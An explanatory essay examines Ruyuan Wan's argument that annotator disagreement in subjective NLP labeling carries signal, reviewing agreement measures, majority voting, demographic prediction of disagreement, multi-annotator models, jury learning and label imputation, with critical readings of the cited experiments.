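# Ruyuan Wan's view of annotator disagreement as signal rather than noise

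## What Wan claims about annotator disagreement

Software that flags insults or scores the mood of a review usually learns from examples that people have labeled by hand. These annotators, often crowd workers who do small paid tasks online, regularly give different labels to the same text. Researchers long treated this annotator disagreement as a defect in the data. A growing number now keep every annotator's labels and model the differences between them, an approach called perspectivism.

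Ruyuan Wan, a doctoral student in informatics at Penn State, has argued in papers with colleagues since 2023 that much of the disagreement over subjective text comes from who the annotators are and how they read, and that a vote should not erase it. She also helped organize the 2026 Pluralistic Alignment Workshop, a meeting on designing AI systems to serve people whose values differ. Its call for papers included methods for handling annotation disagreements.

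### How many labels become one

A research team normally starts by fixing a set of labels, say "offensive" and "not offensive", and writing instructions. It gives each item to several annotators and then computes inter-annotator agreement, a measure of how often they choose the same label. The classic measure for two annotators is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. If both annotators call 90 percent of posts harmless, they would agree on 82 percent of posts by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so an actual agreement of 90 percent yields a kappa of only 0.44. Fleiss' kappa also corrects for chance agreement, but in larger groups of annotators. Teams usually read a higher value as better data. They then take a majority vote, keeping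 only the most common label on each item.

Wan, Kim and Kang (2023), in *Everyone's Voice Matters*, illustrate what majority voting loses with a post from the Social Bias Inference Corpus, a collection of social media posts in which three annotators judged whether each post could offend anyone. The post describes abortion, contraceptives and feminism as parts of a scheme to lower the population. Two white liberal women in their thirties marked it inoffensive, while a 29-year-old Hispanic woman, moderately liberal, marked it offensive. Majority voting labels the post inoffensive, the same label as a post nobody objected to, and a model trained on the voted labels cannot recover the objection. A soft label, which records the share of annotators behind each option (here two thirds and one third), would preserve the split but not the dissenter's reasons.

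A single dissenting vote is weak evidence. The dissenter may have held a view that many readers share, or she may have clicked the wrong button. Majority voting discards her label before anyone has checked which is true.

The issue affects chatbots through preference data, which record which of two or more model responses a person judged better, or more harmful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on these records to score responses, then train a language model to produce responses that score highly. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2024), a single annotator conventionally judges each pair of responses, so there is often no second judgment that could differ from the first.

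### From a number to an interpretation

Wan's view of what disagreement is has changed since the first of these papers. In 2023, Wan and colleagues treated it as a quantity, the share of annotators outside the majority, which was one third for the post about abortion. They trained a language model to predict this share, partly from the annotators' demographics, and contrasted their approach with the older practice of treating disagreement as a mistake to resolve. They assumed that a split could arise because the text is controversial whoever reads it, or because the group of annotators was too narrow to represent the public. They proposed that a team could use the predictions to assign one or two annotators to texts with little expected disagreement and five or more to contested ones.

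A number of this kind leaves out what the dissenter thought. It would be one third whether she found the post sexist, found it paranoid, or misread it.

Later in 2023, Wan and Badillo-Urquiola published a short paper, *Dragonfly_captain at SemEval-2023 Task 11*, for SemEval, a series of competitions in which research teams tackle the same language tasks. They open by asking whose voices an algorithm should learn to replicate, and they object that voting shuts out minority perspectives. Yet they also list ambiguous language and annotators' personal biases among the causes of disagreement, and they still describe it as a defect when they hope for methods to "mitigate" those causes.

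In *Leveraging the Strengths of Qualitative Analysis to Improve Data Annotation*, Wan and Gao (2024) next recommended borrowing a routine for managing disagreement from qualitative data analysis, a method from outside language technology. Sociologists, psychologists and researchers in human-computer interaction use it to label text, reading the material themselves and revising their labels (called codes) as they go. Coders work independently, write down examples of where they differ, then meet and sharpen the definitions. The goal at this stage was still common ground and unambiguous codes, and disagreement was useful as a means of reaching them.

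By November 2025, Wan's emphasis had shifted to annotators as a source of knowledge about the text. *From Noise to Nuance* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares qualitative analysis with the practice in 101 papers on labeling subjective text, and distinguishes two levels of labeling. At the descriptive level, an annotator records what is in the text. At the interpretive level, she offers her own understanding of what the concern is, how strong it is and what purpose might lie behind it. Her answers depend on her positionality, meaning the experiences, values and social position from which she reads. On this account, a bare label captures little of what annotators know. The paper makes five recommendations, including asking annotators for their reasons and for something about their values and experience.

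With this change, if interpretation is what matters, matching labels can hide as much as conflicting ones do, which did not follow from the 2023 work. If two annotators both mark the post about abortion as offensive, one because it insults women and the other because it mocks a belief she holds, any kappa score would count that as perfect agreement.

Wan treats only some annotator disagreement as signal. In the first paper, Wan and colleagues write that disagreement arises "not only due to the potential random error", which concedes that some of it is error. They were also writing about subjective tasks, on which reasonable people can differ. In the 2025 paper, Wan and colleagues still see a place for consensus. They want annotators' reasons partly because reasons make it easier to build agreement afterwards, and they allow that a team content with surface labels may not need their advice.

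They also recount, without objection, a project on irony in Arabic tweets where agreement was poor at first (a kappa of 0.37). After discussion, the researchers refined the definition of irony and added an "ambiguous" label, and two experts then relabeled the whole dataset with a kappa of 0.92. Because the labels and the annotators both changed, the better definition may not explain the whole rise. Still, at least some of the original disagreement was probably not a clash of perspectives worth preserving.

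### The seven myths

The idea that disagreement carries information is older than Wan's work. The standard reference is Aroyo and Welty's *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), which states that "disagreement is not noise but signal". Their evidence came mostly from medical text. Annotators saw a sentence with two highlighted terms, such as a drug and a disease, and chose the relation the sentence expressed between them (treats, causes, prevents and so on). From this work, Aroyo and Welty concluded that seven beliefs about annotation were myths.

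1. There is one truth for every item. In a sentence about a drug and a skin disease, some annotators saw "cause" and others "side effect", and most experts could not tell the two apart in the text either.
2. Disagreement is bad. Teams that suppress it lose a way of finding vague sentences.
3. Detailed guidelines help. They raise agreement, Aroyo and Welty reply, without raising quality. One rulebook assumed that geographic relations never change, and so counted Monica Lewinsky as located in the capital in a sentence about her getting away from it.
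4. One annotator is enough. Projects often have a single person label more than 90 percent of the items, whereas Aroyo and Welty needed about 15 people per sentence before the spread of answers settled.
5. Experts are better. Their medical experts agreed with one another on only 30 percent of sentences, and often marked relations that they knew to be true but that the sentence did not express.
6. All examples are equal. A system that stumbles on a muddled sentence should lose less credit than one that stumbles on a clear one.
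7. Labels stay valid forever. Annotators in the 1990s might have labeled Osama bin Laden a hero in a sentence about the Afghan war against Soviet forces, and a terrorist after 2001.

In the article, Aroyo and Welty also propose a way to find out what a given disagreement is about. They count how many workers chose each relation for a sentence and treat the counts as a vector. The sentence's clarity is the highest cosine between that vector and any single relation, where a cosine of 1 means that the two point in the same direction. If all the workers pick one relation, clarity is 1. If ten workers split evenly between two relations, it falls to about 0.71, and the sentence is probably vague.

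The same counts can reveal a bad set of labels. When workers who choose one relation often choose another alongside it, the two labels overlap, and when "other" is the most popular answer, the list does not suit the material. The counts can also identify bad workers. Aroyo and Welty first set aside the least clear sentences, so that no one is penalized for being assigned many of them. They then look for workers who consistently disagree with the crowd and do not generally agree with any other worker. They report that these measures are more than 90 percent effective at identifying low-quality workers.

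That last test shows most clearly how Wan differs from Aroyo and Welty. They treat the subjectivity of interpretation mostly as a matter of how loosely or literally people read a sentence, so it hardly matters to them who the workers are, which matters a great deal to Wan. Wan and colleagues note that the annotators of the Social Bias Inference Corpus were 82 percent white and 4 percent Black. In such a pool, someone from a small group could disagree with most of the others on posts about race, find few who answer as she does, and look much like a careless worker. Checking for others who answer the same way gives some protection, but only if the project recruited such people. For a sentence about antibiotics and typhus, the risk is slight and the filter is sensible.

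### When disagreement is a fault

There is a serious case for the older view that doesn't depend on there being one true answer. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) separates two purposes that a dataset in natural language processing (NLP) can serve. Descriptive annotation surveys what different people believe, so it invites annotators to use their own judgment. (This sense of "descriptive" is unrelated to the descriptive level in Wan's 2025 paper.) Prescriptive annotation encodes one belief, set out in guidelines that annotators are supposed to apply whatever they think themselves. A social media company that must enforce a written policy needs prescriptive annotation. In that case disagreement does signal a fault, because either someone misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were inadequate.

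To show how much the instructions matter, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Group | Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | Whether the post meets the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
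| Control | The prescriptive question with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

In the control group, asking about "criteria" and supplying a definition did not improve agreement, so people without detailed rules apparently fell back on their own views. Detailed rules removed most of the disagreement.

Aroyo and Welty would answer that the rules only made the scores look better. The experiment cannot settle that, because a kappa of 0.78 shows that annotators applied the same rule, not that the rule was a good one. But outsiders can read a written rule and object to it, which is an advantage over a majority vote. Röttger and colleagues admit that the people who write the rule may disregard minority beliefs if they leave marginalized people out of the drafting. Wan's worry about whose voice counts therefore still applies under prescriptive annotation, but to the writing of the guidelines.

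Röttger and colleagues say neither approach is superior. They criticize datasets whose creators never chose between the two, and which therefore neither survey beliefs properly nor apply one belief consistently. This seems right, and it means that disagreement is worth keeping as a record of perspective, as Wan claims, only when the project set out to learn what people think. Even then, an annotation error, such as a slip or a misread instruction, looks exactly like a sincere minority view in the data.

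By 2026 the field had moved much closer to Wan's view. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, surveyed more than 120 works and found a steady shift from removing disagreement to predicting it. Wan's 2023 paper is among those that predict it directly. They sort the causes of disagreement into three types. Data factors include ambiguous wording and missing context. Task factors include unclear instructions, the choice of rating scale and the order of the items. Annotator factors include moral values, group identity and simple error. These factors can interact. For example, readers from different social groups may interpret an ambiguous phrase differently.

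Xu and Jurgens report two findings that count against a simple reading of Wan. First, annotators' race and politics are associated with different judgments of toxicity, but demographics do not consistently explain differences over word similarity or even sentiment. Second, they cite work by Abercrombie and colleagues in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25 percent of the time across four tasks. If one person's answers to a yes-or-no question vary that much, two people with identical leanings would differ about as often. In the descriptive group of Röttger and colleagues, pairs of annotators differed about 26 percent of the time.

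The tasks differ, so subtracting one figure from the other would be a mistake. Some evidence also points in the other direction. The descriptive and control groups did not differ systematically in which posts divided them, and carelessness alone should not concentrate disagreement on particular posts. But ambiguous posts could produce that pattern as easily as conflicting values could.

Xu and Jurgens warn that observed disagreement may mix perspective with confusion and fatigue, and they ask for annotation practices that deliberately draw out the meaningful part. Wan and colleagues' 2025 proposal to collect reasons along with labels is one candidate, because a reason can show a misreading that isn't visible from the label alone. They support the proposal with an argument and an imagined example, but did not test whether tired or hurried annotators would give useful reasons.

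## Predicting disagreement from text and demographics

Asking annotators for their reasons takes time, and most existing datasets contain only labels. In their 2023 paper, Wan and colleagues used existing data: the text, the labels and, in two datasets, a few facts about each annotator. They concluded that knowing annotators' demographics helps predict how much they will disagree. The model's scores rose sharply when it received one annotator's demographics with each text, but this change also multiplied the amount of training data, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

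### Turning votes into a target

Both of their measures start from r, the share of annotators who chose the most common label on a text.

binary disagreement = 1 if r < 1, and 0 if r = 1

continuous disagreement = 1 − r

For the post about abortion and contraceptives, which split its annotators two to one, r is 2/3, the binary label is 1 and the continuous label is 1/3. With five annotators, a 4-to-1 vote gives a continuous label of 1/5. Wan and colleagues also work through the sentence "It's okay to have abortion", for which annotators estimated how many people would agree. Three chose "controversial" and the other two each chose a different answer, so the continuous label is 2/5. The label would also be 2/5 if those two had agreed with each other, and failing to distinguish these cases is a weakness in a project about minority voices.

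The published scores probably use this scale stretched to run from 0 to 1. In *SBIC Disagreement*, the copy of the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) data released on Hugging Face, the labels are 0, 0.5 and 1 where the formula gives 0, 1/3 and 2/3. Some worked examples in the paper also use the released values.

The predictor is RoBERTa, a language model from 2019 that had already learned from large amounts of English text. Wan and colleagues trained it further on each dataset to minimize the mean squared error, which is the average squared gap between predicted and recorded disagreement. They also sorted the continuous predictions into categories and computed F1, a score that balances false alarms against misses and has a maximum of 100. With the text as the only input, the continuous label gave these results:

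| Dataset | What annotators judged | Annotators per text | F1 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBIC | Whether a social media post could offend anyone | 3 | 66.0 | 0.086 |
| Social Chemistry 101 | How many people would agree with a moral rule of thumb | 5 | 52.3 | 0.056 |
| Scruples Dilemmas | Which of two actions is less ethical | 5 | 34.2 | 0.165 |
| DynaSent | Whether a Yelp review is positive, negative or neutral | 5 | 11.8 | 0.114 |
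| Wikipedia Politeness | How polite a request to another editor is | 5 | 56.8 | 0.110 |

The wording of a text partly predicts how much people will disagree about it, though much less for sentiment than for offensiveness. The binary label did worse on most of the datasets. On Social Chemistry and Dilemmas, the binary model predicted 0 for every text and scored an F1 of 0, and Wan and colleagues concluded that the label is unreliable on those datasets. A failed training run seems to me a likelier explanation than a bad label.

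Predicting 0 for every text produced a squared error of 0.905 on Social Chemistry, which means that about nine in ten texts had some dissent. Always predicting 1 would have produced a much smaller error.

Social Chemistry also differs from the others because its annotators estimated how common a moral view is. Two annotators could share a view and still give different estimates.

### Adding the annotators

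Only the SBIC and Social Chemistry datasets include annotator demographics. Both record age, race and gender; SBIC also records politics, and Social Chemistry also records education. Wan and colleagues gave the model this information in two ways. One SBIC post, for example, had three annotators, all white women, aged 22, 34 and 57. In the group version, the model receives one input that lists all three women, followed by the post. In the personal version, it receives three inputs, each with one woman's details followed by the post. All three have the same target, the disagreement of the whole group, which is 0 here because the women agreed.

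These are the results when the details take the form of a list such as "age: 22, politics: liberal". Full sentences gave similar numbers.

| Input | SBIC F1 | SBIC squared error | Social Chemistry F1 | Social Chemistry squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 66.0 | 0.086 | 52.3 | 0.056 |
| Text and group demographics | 64.6 | 0.087 | 16.9 | 0.073 |
| Text and personal demographics | 85.6 | 0.033 | 50.7 | 0.009 |

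With personal demographics, predictions on SBIC improved substantially by both squared error and F1. On Social Chemistry, squared error fell by more than 80 percent but F1 also fell slightly, an odd combination that Wan and colleagues do not explain. Group demographics made no real difference on SBIC and clearly worsened predictions on Social Chemistry.

### What the extra rows could explain

The group input contains everything in the personal input and more. Whether three people disagree depends on all three of them, and the profile of one 34-year-old white woman contains no information about the other two. If demographics were the reason for the gains, the group version should have gained the most. RoBERTa may have handled the long lists badly, as the collapse on Social Chemistry suggests. That would explain why the group version failed, but not why a single profile helped so much.

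Wan and colleagues suggest that the personal version works because it resembles real annotation, in which each person labels a text without knowing the others. Another possible explanation they mention is that adding personal demographics "can be considered as oversampling". In this version, each SBIC post appears three times and each Social Chemistry rule five times, always with the same target. Over 15 passes through the training data, the model trains on each post 45 times and each rule 75 times, instead of 15.

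Repeating texts lengthens training, and it could also inflate test scores if copies of the same text appeared in both the training and test data, because the model could memorize the answers. Each SBIC row has two other rows with the same text. If a team randomly assigns 80 percent of rows to training, the chance that at least one of those two is in the training set is about 96 percent (1 − 0.2²) for a row in the test set. For Social Chemistry, where each row has four others with the same text, the chance is 99.8 percent.

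It is unclear whether this happened, because neither the paper nor the README that Wan and colleagues published with their code describes the split. According to HackMD's *Social Bias Frames*, a description of the original corpus, each post and its annotations are in one part of the data, so there would be no leak on SBIC if the team kept that division.

An appendix to the paper strengthens the suspicion that repetition did much of the work, at least on Social Chemistry. Wan and colleagues tried the text with one personal attribute at a time:

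| Input for Social Chemistry | F1 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Text and all four attributes | 50.7 | 0.009 |
| Text and age | 49.39 | 0.008 |
| Text and education | 47.04 | 0.009 |
| Text and race | 47.04 | 0.009 |
| Text and gender | 47.04 | 0.008 |
| Demographics without text | 14.0 | 0.134 |

Adding any single demographic attribute reduced the squared error from 0.056 to 0.009 or less. Race alone reduced it as much as all four attributes together. Yet 89 percent of annotators in this pool were white, so for most rows race indicated only that the annotator belonged to the large majority. Three different attributes also produced exactly the same F1, as would happen if the model made little use of them.

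Wan and colleagues do have some evidence that demographics matter. They applied LIME, which alters parts of an input to find which words affect a prediction, and found that the demographic words had an effect. But a model can use a feature without predicting any better. An easy control would be to repeat each text three or five times without demographics, keep all copies on the same side of the split, and compare the results. Until someone runs it, the 2023 paper is decent evidence that text predicts disagreement, but weak evidence that demographics do.

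### The 140 invented annotators

Wan and colleagues also tried to tell whether disagreement came from a controversial text or an unrepresentative pool of annotators, the two sources they had assumed.

Wan and colleagues built 140 artificial profiles, one for every combination of four genders, seven ethnicities and five age bands. They then sampled 600 texts from each of the two datasets, paired each text with every profile, and had the trained model predict the disagreement. If the 140 predictions for a text barely vary, they attribute its disagreement to the text. If the predictions vary widely and lie far from the recorded value, they attribute it to the annotators.

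For most Social Chemistry texts, the average prediction was close to the recorded disagreement. An exception was "It is understandable to want to spend holidays with family", with a recorded disagreement of 0.5 but an average prediction of 0.04. Wan and colleagues interpret such cases as a sign that other annotators would have agreed more. That may be true here, but the model could also have predicted 0.04 from the bland wording alone, and a couple of careless clicks could have produced the 0.5.

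A deeper problem is that the model was trained with the same target for every annotator of a text, which taught it to keep its prediction steady when the profile changed. Its predictions would therefore tend to be steady across the 140 profiles even if real people differed a great deal.

The model also had little training data for many profiles. About 1 percent of SBIC annotators were non-binary, and the pool was mostly white, so a prediction for a non-binary Native Hawaiian over 60 is mostly extrapolation. The profiles also omit politics, although the SBIC model was trained with it. The simulation collected no new opinions from people and measures only how sensitive one model is to a few words at the start of its input. Wan and colleagues propose using the results to choose annotators, but a team that did so would be relying on guesses about the groups it had failed to recruit. They do warn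 that systems trained on demographics could acquire new biases against some groups.

### Comparing groups of three

Later in 2023, Wan and Badillo-Urquiola compared the labels given by different groups more directly. They used the HS-Brexit dataset, in which the same six annotators judged each tweet about Brexit for hate speech. Three annotators were Muslim immigrants living in the UK, which the researchers call the target group, and three were non-Muslim immigrants. A t-test, which compares two averages relative to the spread of the data, gave t = −10.91 and a p-value of about 9 × 10⁻²⁷. They conclude that the groups judged hate speech differently, and that the non-Muslim group saw more of it.

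That direction is surprising, since one might expect the people under attack to notice more hate. The sign of t depends on which group's average is subtracted from the other's, and the paper gives neither the order nor the averages. The direction is unconfirmed until it is checked against the averages in the dataset paper by Akhtar and colleagues (2021).

The tiny p-value is strong evidence that these two groups of three annotators differ, but weak evidence about Muslim and non-Muslim immigrants in general. With up to 952 tweets, each group contributed as many as 2,856 labels, but those labels came from only three people, so one annotator with an unusually high or low threshold for hate speech could shift a group's average across the whole dataset.

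ArMIS, a set of Arabic tweets about women, had three annotators: a moderate woman, a liberal woman and a conservative man. The moderate woman and the conservative man did not differ significantly (p = 0.318). The liberal woman differed from both and found much less misogyny. Gender alone doesn't explain this, and with one person of each type, politics can't be separated from personality. Wan and Badillo-Urquiola acknowledge that three annotators cannot show whether the difference extends to other people like them. The same caution applies to HS-Brexit, though they don't raise it there.

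They also trained RoBERTa to predict the level of agreement, this time from text alone. On ArMIS, its cross-entropy, which measures how far predicted probabilities are from the recorded ones, was 0.688. Always guessing 50-50 would score 0.693 (using natural logarithms), so the model had learned almost nothing, probably because RoBERTa was trained on English text. The paper's claim that demographics play a significant role is based on the t-tests.

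### From group averages to individual people

*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) introduced POPQUORN, a dataset of 45,000 annotations from 1,484 people who matched the US population by sex, age and race. For one task, 262 of them rated the offensiveness of 1,500 Reddit comments from 1 to 5. Black annotators rated the same comments about 0.29 points higher than white annotators did, and people aged 60 to 64 rated them about 0.31 points higher than the youngest group did. Men's and women's ratings did not differ significantly.

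Pei and Jurgens adjusted for the comment but not for the individual annotator, so 50 ratings from one person count as 50 independent pieces of evidence, and the tests probably overstate significance. They also found demographic gaps in reading comprehension, where an answer can be plainly wrong. People with graduate degrees did better, for instance, so a gap between groups does not always reflect a difference in perspective.

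Even a solid difference of 0.29 points on a five-point scale is a poor guide to what one person will say. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of prediction by training Llama 3 8B, an openly available language model, to predict the label a particular annotator gave a particular text. They combined five datasets, including the POPQUORN ratings of offensiveness and politeness, for a total of 147,648 annotations by 2,614 people. Some versions of the model received only the text, while others also received the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an arbitrary ID number, or both.

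They split the data in two ways. When the test set had new texts but annotators from the training data, demographics improved predictions on all five tasks. Annotator ID numbers improved them much more, and adding demographics to the IDs did not help substantially further. When the test set had annotators who were not in the training data, demographics gave almost no improvement over text alone.

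Orlikowski and colleagues attribute the contrast to how common each annotator's demographic profile was. Demographics helped mainly for people whose combination of attributes was unique in the test data, and gave no consistent gain for people with a common profile. The model was apparently using rare profiles to identify individuals, learning how each person labels but little about the groups they belong to.

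The same thing could happen in Wan's data, where exact ages make profiles more distinctive. In the released SBIC file, one worker, a moderately liberal white man of 35, accounts for seven of the first hundred or so rows, and all seven have a disagreement label of 0. A model could learn that texts with his profile tend to be uncontested without learning anything about moderately liberal white men in general. *Beyond Demographics* shows that a real improvement from adding demographics need not mean that the model has learned how social groups interpret texts. It doesn't refute the 2023 result, because it predicts individual labels rather than how much annotators disagree.

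Shetty, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Who Disagrees*, reach a conclusion much closer to Wan's. Their model, DiADEM, learns a weight for each demographic attribute, and its training penalizes it for misjudging how much an item's labels vary. On DICES, a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, its predicted disagreement correlated at 0.75 with the actual disagreement. It outperformed earlier neural models and large language models that were prompted without further training. Race and age had the largest weights on DICES and on a second dataset about political offense.

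This is a strong result for predicting disagreement, but the correlation alone does not show how much demographics contributed. Text alone predicts some disagreement, and DiADEM's training on the variation between labels may account for part of its lead. The large weight on race shows that the model relied on race, but in a small pool race can also help identify individual annotators. Orlikowski and colleagues included a 350-conversation version of DICES among their five datasets, and there too demographics brought negligible gains for new annotators. Addressing the dispute would require comparing DiADEM with and without demographics on people absent from its training data.

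The two findings may still be compatible. Orlikowski and colleagues note that annotator characteristics alone explain less than 10 percent of the variation in labels across several datasets. An effect that small is easy to miss in one person's answers but can show up in an average over many people. They also acknowledge that predictions for whole groups might turn out differently.

Later work gives this some support. In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (2026), demographics improved a model's estimates of the crowd's average rating, most clearly when the researchers averaged its predictions for each item. In *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026) report that a model that needs only each annotator's group membership predicted group-level toxicity judgments better.

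The benefit also depends on the data. According to *When Does Demographic Information Help?* (2026), a paper on hate speech, demographics help most when annotators mostly agree on the training texts but disagree on the test texts. They also help more when the same demographic groups appear in both. In *McMaster at LeWiDi-2025*, Sawkar, Shetty and colleagues (2025) found that combining attributes improved predictions across four tasks, though a single attribute sometimes did best.

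Demographics are therefore more useful for deciding whom to recruit for an annotation project than for guessing what people who didn't take part would have said. If a team already has some of a person's labels, those are a better guide to how that person would answer. In tests by Orlikowski and colleagues, models that could link annotators to their earlier labels also came closest to the real spread of answers on the most contested texts.

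## Models that keep each annotator's judgment

A model has to learn from each person separately to link annotators to their earlier labels. The best-known design comes from *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021). It uses a single model trained to predict the labels of every annotator in a dataset at once.

### One output per annotator

The model begins with BERT, a close relative of RoBERTa, which turns a post into a list of 768 numbers. All annotators share this part, the encoder. Each annotator also has a small final layer of her own, which turns the 768 numbers into a prediction of the label she would give. The training loss for post i is a sum over the labels that people actually gave:

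L_i = Σ CE(ŷ_ij, y_ij), summed over each annotator j who labeled post i

Here y_ij is annotator j's label, ŷ_ij is the model's prediction of it, and CE is cross-entropy. If three of 18 annotators labeled a post, their labels update only those three annotators' final layers and the shared encoder. Because the encoder is shared, predictions for an annotator with few labels benefit from everyone else's labels.

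The main test used the Gab Hate Corpus, 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, each judged for hate speech by at least three of 18 annotators. To compare the design with ordinary training, Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues took the majority vote of the 18 outputs and checked it against the majority label from the annotators who had judged that post.

| Training method | F1 on the majority label | Training time (minutes) |
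|---|---|---|
| One model, trained on majority-voted labels | 57.3 | 20.5 |
| A separate model for each annotator | 53.5 | 158.4 |
| Shared encoder, one joint final layer | 56.9 | 22.8 |
| Shared encoder, a final layer for each annotator | 59.5 | 22.3 |

Taking the majority vote after training worked slightly better than taking it before. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest that majority labels are inconsistent, because two posts with the same insult can get opposite labels if different people judge them.

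The advantage was less clear on GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments that 82 annotators labeled for emotions such as anger and joy. The multi-annotator model beat ordinary training on only two of six emotions. When the researchers kept only the 53 annotators with more than 1,000 labels, it did better on four, though the ranges of scores still overlapped. Some annotators had never marked a particular emotion in the training data, so the model had no positive examples for learning how they would label it.

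A better reason to use the design is that it shows when people are likely to disagree. If a share p of the outputs call a post hateful, their variance is p(1 − p), which is 0 when they are unanimous and 0.25 when they split evenly. On the Gab posts, this variance tracked real disagreement better than two standard measures of a model's confidence. It averaged 0.049 when the model's final answer was right and 0.170 when it was wrong, so a platform could send high-variance posts to a human moderator. However, a model trained to predict disagreement directly from the text, similar to Wan's 2023 model, tracked it about as well (a correlation of 0.47), so a team that only wants to know how much people will disagree doesn't need to model each annotator.

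Wan and colleagues correctly object that multi-annotator models still end in a majority vote, which can produce the wrong label. Everyone who judged the post "It's OK to be a Nazi!!" called it hate speech, but only 8 of the multi-annotator model's 18 outputs did, so its final label was "not hate". The model trained on majority labels got it right. The variance among the 18 outputs was 0.247, almost the maximum, so a moderator could have caught the mistake.

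The objection applies more to the final aggregation step than to the model's design. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues leave the choice of aggregation method open and suggest that a platform could treat a narrow "not hate" result as "hate". The model keeps the individual predictions until that step, which a model trained on majority-vote labels cannot do.

The number of annotators is another limit, since some datasets have thousands. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues proposed grouping annotators who tend to agree and giving each group one output. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) uses this approach and reports better results than both majority-vote training and models of individual annotators. However, an annotator who resembles no one else must still join a group, and Wan worries most about such annotators.

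### Choosing a jury

If a model can predict what each annotator would say, someone can decide whose predictions should count. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets whoever deploys the model make that decision. Its example is a toxicity filter built on 107,620 social media comments. A pool of 17,280 people rated the comments, five to each, on a scale from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic).

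The model predicts how an annotator would rate a comment that nobody has rated, using the text, the annotator's identity and the groups she belongs to (gender, race, politics and so on). The user then fills 12 jury seats by description, for instance "six women and six men". The system draws annotators who fit, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this 100 times with different people and takes the median result, so a few odd jurors or bad predictions have little effect. A result of 1 or more counts as toxic.

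Suppose the model predicts that women will rate a joke about women drivers 1.4 on average and men will rate it 0.7 (these numbers are invented).

| Jury | Calculation | Average | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 men, 3 women | (9 × 0.7 + 3 × 1.4) / 12 | 0.875 | Not toxic |
| 7 men, 5 women | (7 × 0.7 + 5 × 1.4) / 12 | 0.992 | Not toxic |
| 6 men, 6 women | (6 × 0.7 + 6 × 1.4) / 12 | 1.05 | Toxic |

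Each person's predicted opinion stays the same across the rows, but moving three seats from men to women reverses the verdict. The system can search for the smallest change that does this, which Gordon and colleagues call a counterfactual jury.

Although users choose seats by group, the model, like those of Orlikowski and colleagues, relies heavily on information about individual annotators. Its predictions of single ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.81 for a version that used only group membership and 0.90 for an ordinary classifier. The improvement was largest for Black annotators, for whom the average error fell from 1.12 to 0.65.

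Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities, mostly on the chat platform Discord, to each compose a jury for a hypothetical platform. They could analyze 16 of the juries. These had 2.9 times the share of non-white members in the original pool of annotators, and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members. On average, the juries reversed 13.6 percent of an ordinary classifier's decisions. Pairs of annotators disagreed 46.4 percent of the time on comments where the decision was reversed, compared with 37.2 percent on the others.

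Choosing different jurors accounts for only part of the 13.6 percent. The ordinary classifier was a different model trained on aggregated labels, so even a jury that mirrored the original annotators would probably have reversed some of the classifier's decisions.

A changed decision is also not necessarily a better one. Thirteen of the 16 moderators said they wanted diversity or equal representation, and ten gave priority to the groups that the sample comments attacked. These aims can conflict: for the joke about women drivers, equal representation gives women six seats on the jury, while priority for the people attacked gives them more. Jury learning can calculate the result of either policy but can't determine which is fair. Gordon and colleagues accept this, and note that a user who picks racist jurors will get a racist model.

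"Jury Learning" recommends that organizations publish their jury's composition so that others can challenge it. I think this is the method's main advantage, because someone then has to defend the composition. Majority voting also has a jury, made up of whoever took the paid labeling task, but nobody chose it and few people know who was on it. Wan's objection still applies in part, because outnumbered jurors still lose.

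### Filling in the missing labels

These models have to predict most of the labels they use. In the Gab Hate Corpus, 18 annotators and 27,665 posts make 497,970 possible labels, but the annotators gave only 86,529 of them, or 17 percent. In the Social Bias Inference Corpus the figure is about 1 percent, because three of 304 annotators judged each post. If the only annotator who would have objected to a post never saw it, no method of counting the existing labels will recover her objection.

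In *Annotation Imputation to Individualize Predictions*, Lowmanstone, Wan and colleagues (2023) tried to predict every label that annotators never gave. They treated a dataset as a spreadsheet with a row for each text and a column for each annotator. Two of their three methods came from recommender systems, which predict how someone would rate a film from the ratings of people with similar taste. These methods represent each text and each annotator as a short list of numbers, learned so that combining a text's list with an annotator's list reproduces the known label. The third method was the multi-annotator model of Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues.

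On four of six datasets, a recommender method called neural collaborative filtering was the most accurate at predicting labels that the team had hidden. The multi-annotator model was the most accurate on the other two. But using neural collaborative filtering to fill in the missing labels made opinion look more uniform than it was, reducing the variance of the labels on all six datasets. The share of annotators outside the majority still rose on the politeness and SBIC datasets. In one Social Chemistry example, two of the methods greatly overstated how many people would choose the middle answer.

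Lower variance is expected, because when a method has little data on an annotator, its safest prediction is close to what similar people said. This pulls predictions for unusual annotators toward the rest. The resulting soft labels can't be checked against the truth, because the original ones come from as few as three people and may be unrepresentative.

Training on the completed data mostly made predictions worse. The team trained the multi-annotator model on the original labels and on data imputed by neural collaborative filtering, then measured how well it predicted individual people's labels:

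| Dataset and level of disagreement | F1, original labels | F1, imputed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness, low | 0.481 | 0.352 |
| Politeness, high | 0.193 | 0.121 |
| Gab Hate Corpus, low | 0.965 | 0.968 |
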